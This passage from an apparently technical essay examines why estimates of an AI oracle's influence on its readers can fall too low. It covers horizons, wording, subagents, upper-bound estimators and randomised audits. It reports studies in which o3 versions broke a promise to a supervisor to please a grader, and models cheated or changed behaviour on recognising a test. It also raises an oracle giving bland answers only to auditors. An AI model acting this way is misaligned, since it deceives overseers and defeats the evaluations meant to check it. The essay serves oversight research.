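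Giving distant states less weight can hide a delayed effect almost as well as a short horizon does. The empowerment estimator for language models by Song and colleagues samples later states at random, with distant states less likely to be sampled. With a discount factor of 0.9, only about 4 per cent of the sampled states are more than 30 steps away. An answer that has no effect for 30 steps and then determines 1 bit of every later state therefore adds at most 0.042 bits to the score.

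A short horizon can also make two different systems look the same. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, simulated an agent that moves left or right around a ring. In one version, the effect of a move depends on when the agent makes it, so the order of the moves matters. In the other, timing makes no difference. Both score 1.05 bits over one step, but over two steps the first scores 1.66 bits and the second 1.12.

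But lengthening the horizon doesn't always help. At three steps the first version scores slightly less (1.63 bits), probably because noise builds up while the measure counts only the final position. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a more cautious definition, which counts the whole sequence of states and lets the agent react to what it sees. This gives a score at least as high as a fixed plan or the final state alone would. The sequence still has to end somewhere, so an auditor who follows an oracle's readers for one year will miss any effects that appear in the second year.

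### Differences in wording

To estimate an oracle's influence from text, an auditor usually has to group answers that mean the same thing. Song and colleagues do this so that two descriptions of the same grid square count as one state. This is sensible for a grid, but people respond to wording as well as meaning.

For example, an oracle could tell patients either that an operation succeeds 90 per cent of the time or that it fails 10 per cent of the time. Suppose 90 per cent of patients agree to the operation after the first wording and 50 per cent after the second. If the oracle uses each wording half the time, its choice of wording has 0.147 bits of influence over the patient's decision, but an auditor who counts both wordings as the same output will measure none.

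This error can only underestimate influence, because merging answers never raises their mutual information with an outcome. As training removes the influence the auditor can see, what remains may lie increasingly in tone, emphasis and order. Finer groups would reveal more of it but require much more data. Song and colleagues found that counting every sentence separately worked badly when they paraphrased their games.

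Developers can instead remove the differences. If ordinary software turns the oracle's output into a fixed sentence, such as "The chance of success is 90 per cent", the oracle can't choose the wording. This is practical for a verifier but not for an oracle that has to explain its reasoning.

### Influence that moves elsewhere

Relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and empowerment all measure what one system can do. If that system sets up another, the measure may not cover what the new system does. Naiff and Goel discuss this as the subagent problem.

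They report that a penalty for losing abilities still works when an agent creates a subagent. A penalty for gaining abilities may not work unless the subagent remains under the agent's control, so that its actions count as the agent's own. The penalty for gaining abilities is therefore most likely to fail when the subagent is independent, which may also be when people would most want to know about it.

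An oracle can't build anything itself, but its users can build what it suggests. The empowerment penalty described earlier penalises an oracle for suggesting that the user connect it to their email. If it suggests connecting a different company's assistant instead, its own future options don't change, so it gets the same score as if it had only given a forecast, even if the user follows the suggestion and gives that assistant access to their email.

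An auditor could correct for this by measuring the oracle, its users and their other software together. But the other software changes often and belongs to other people, and widening the boundary makes it harder to tell which effects the oracle caused. A measure of changes in the world, such as the one with billions of features, avoids having to decide who acted but brings back the problem of choosing the features.

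The effects of influence can also cancel out before anyone measures them. An adviser might persuade an investor to sell shares on Monday and buy them back on Friday. A measure based only on the investor's final holdings would show no influence, although the investor was out of the market for four days and paid two sets of fees. Impact penalties can encourage such reversals, as with the agent that rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt.

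Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes the incentive to undo earlier actions. But Naiff and Goel point out that some reversals are desirable, such as a robot closing the door it opened to fetch groceries. Doing nothing can also be a bad standard of comparison. A self-driving car that does nothing halfway round a bend will crash, and an oracle that falls silent while guiding a pilot through a landing may be no safer.

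### Evidence from training against a score

A penalty that targets harm directly may still leave some of it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes language-model agents that ask each other for favours, some of which would damage the work of an absent team. An explicit penalty for this damage reduced the share of these risky favours that caused harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. The share of all favours that the agents granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, so part of the improvement came from helping less.

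*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation and adjusts the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, during use, so $\lambda$ doesn't have to be guessed. This gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. But the guarantees only limit how often the score is too high, so they won't restrict any kind of influence that the score doesn't measure.

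Research on reinforcement learning suggests that training can also teach a model to pay attention to how it is scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose reward came from an automatic grader. A model that seeks a high score from the grader behaves exactly like one that tries to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish them, the researchers changed the models' beliefs about the grader.

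1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and training manuals, in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty.
2. They wrote a second set with these preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
4. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task.

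| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced honesty with trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the models became more likely to side with the grader during training, while their preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed comparatively little.

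These versions of o3 had received no safety training, and the grader wasn't measuring influence. The results are still relevant to an influence penalty, because its estimator would be part of the grader. A model that had learned to track its grader might learn what the estimator scores as low influence, which can differ from actually having little influence. If its training works as designed, Scientist AI would avoid this problem, unless its developers kept whichever version had the lowest influence score.

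### Systems that recognise a test

A score from a test is useful only if the system behaves the same way in ordinary use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7 per cent. The same line reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The post describes these results as very tentative, and they come from a single environment.

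Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a substantial effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. This may help explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line also described what the benchmark measured.

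*EvalDetectBench* (2026) says that tests can err in both directions, because a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it realises that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested, but it still calls awareness of being tested "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

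Developers' reports don't settle how large the effect is. Anthropic's investigators examined the internal activations of Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits and found that awareness of the test shaped a choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how the choices changed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

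Effective empowerment is vulnerable to this problem because it depends on what the system does during the test. An oracle that gave bland, predictable answers to auditors and varied, persuasive ones to customers would get too low a score, even though it can give the same number of answers in both settings.

### Bounds from above

Limits on the number of possible answers need no estimate, and training can't make them wrong, provided that the developers have counted every output. Such limits are too loose to be useful for long text, so an auditor would need another kind of upper bound there.

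Cheng and colleagues devised an estimator that approaches the true value from above:

$$I_{\text{CLUB}} = \mathbb{E}_{p(a,y)}\big[\log_2 p(y \mid a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(a)}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(y)}\big[\log_2 p(y \mid a)\big]$$

The first term averages over answers and outcomes that occurred together, and the second averages over random pairings. If the answers affect the outcomes, the real pairs will be more probable than the random ones. Cheng and colleagues prove that the difference between the two terms is at least the mutual information if $p(y \mid a)$, the probability of each outcome after each answer, is known exactly.

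With human readers, somebody has to estimate this probability, and the guarantee can fail. If an engineer follows a verifier's verdict nine times out of ten, and both verdicts are equally common, the true mutual information is 0.531 bits. The table shows the CLUB estimate for different probabilities that a neural network might assign to the engineer following the verdict.

| How often the network thinks the engineer follows the verdict | CLUB estimate |
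|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.234 bits |
| 90% (correct) | 1.268 bits |
| 99% | 2.652 bits |

A network that underestimates the engineer's trust can give a figure below the true value, so a penalty would favour verifiers whose readers the network misjudges in this way. Cheng and colleagues show that the figure is still an upper bound if the network's joint distribution of answers and outcomes is closer to the true distribution than to one in which the two are independent. Checking this condition requires knowing the true distribution. Even the correct network gives a bound of 1.268 bits here, which is looser than the 1 bit obtained by counting the verdicts. CLUB is more useful when the answers are read by another program whose responses the auditor can calculate from its code.

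### Withholding and replacing answers

Auditors can measure an answer's effect directly by changing what some readers receive. Withholding answers at random shows whether readers act differently without one. Replacing answers at random shows how much readers' actions depend on which answer they get, which is closer to what empowerment measures.

The random draw should happen after the system has answered a real question. The system then cannot know whether its answer will reach anyone, so recognising tests gives it no advantage. The counterfactual oracle already hides a small random share of its answers, and these cases could serve as a comparison group.

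For a simple verifier, such an experiment can give an upper bound on influence. Suppose an auditor replaces the verdicts on 2,000 harmless items, so that 1,000 readers see "valid" and 1,000 see "invalid", and exactly 500 readers in each group accept the item. The estimated influence is zero, but the true acceptance rates may still differ, since the counts could match by chance.

1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, one can be 99 per cent confident that both true acceptance rates are between 44.5 and 55.5 per cent.
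2. The verifier's influence is greatest if the rates are at opposite ends of this range.
3. The channel capacity is then about 0.009 bits, so this is the upper bound.

With only 100 readers in each group, the bound would be about 0.09 bits. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) gives a general method for variables with a limited number of values that needs no assumptions about their distribution.

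The number of readers needed rises with the number of possible answers. Showing each value of a 16-bit probability to 1,000 readers would take about 65 million readers. The bound is also an average over readers, so it could miss strong influence over a few people or opposite effects that cancel out. It applies only to the kinds of items in the experiment, and an auditor can't ethically hand out random verdicts on bridges or cancer treatments. If readers come to trust the verifier more, the auditor will have to repeat the experiment.

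### Testing the measure itself

Before relying on a score, an auditor can try the measure on systems whose influence is known. Tsiokos uses two null tests, in which the correct score is zero. In one, the system has only one possible action, so it must score 0 bits at every horizon even though its surroundings keep changing. The equivalent for an oracle is a program that always prints the same sentence.

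In the other null test, an external schedule determines what happens next, and the system's actions have no effect. The correct model gives 0 bits, but if the auditor mistakes the schedule for the system's own choice, the measure gives 1 bit. An auditor of a weather oracle would make this mistake by assuming that the forecasts caused the weather they track.

Null tests detect scores that are too high, but a certificate of low influence can be wrong because the score is too low. An estimator that always returned zero would pass every null test. The auditor therefore also needs to test the measure on systems with a known amount of influence, such as a program that controls a simulated reader through exactly 1 bit, to check whether it detects that influence.

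Højmark and colleagues checked their own method in this way. They trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then tested whether the method could identify each model's target. It identified the grader and leadership targets on all four sets of tasks, but on three of them it found that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training rather than the method, which shows how hard it can be to plant a property cleanly enough to test for it. Even an estimator that finds planted influence may miss other kinds that nobody thought to plant.

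| Fault | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty lowers an estimate but not the true value | Count the possible answers, or use an upper-bound estimator | Counting is too loose for long text, and a learned upper bound can be too low |
| Developers select the version with the lowest score | Measure it again on new data | Errors that affect both measurements |
| The auditor omits an outcome | Record all readers' decisions and analyse them together | Lost options that don't yet affect any decision |
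| The horizon is too short or the discount too steep | Count the whole sequence of later states | Effects after the auditor stops watching |
| Grouping hides differences in wording | Use finer groups or fixed sentences | Finer groups need more data, and fixed sentences rule out explanations |
| Influence moves to another system or a user | Measure the oracle with its users and their software | The boundary is disputable and the software changes |
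| Later actions cancel earlier ones | Compare each action with doing nothing at that moment | Doing nothing may itself be harmful |
| The system recognises the test | Replace answers at random after it has given them | Unethical where the stakes are high, and impractical with many possible answers |
| The estimator is faulty | Try it on systems with no influence and with known influence | Kinds of influence that nobody planted |
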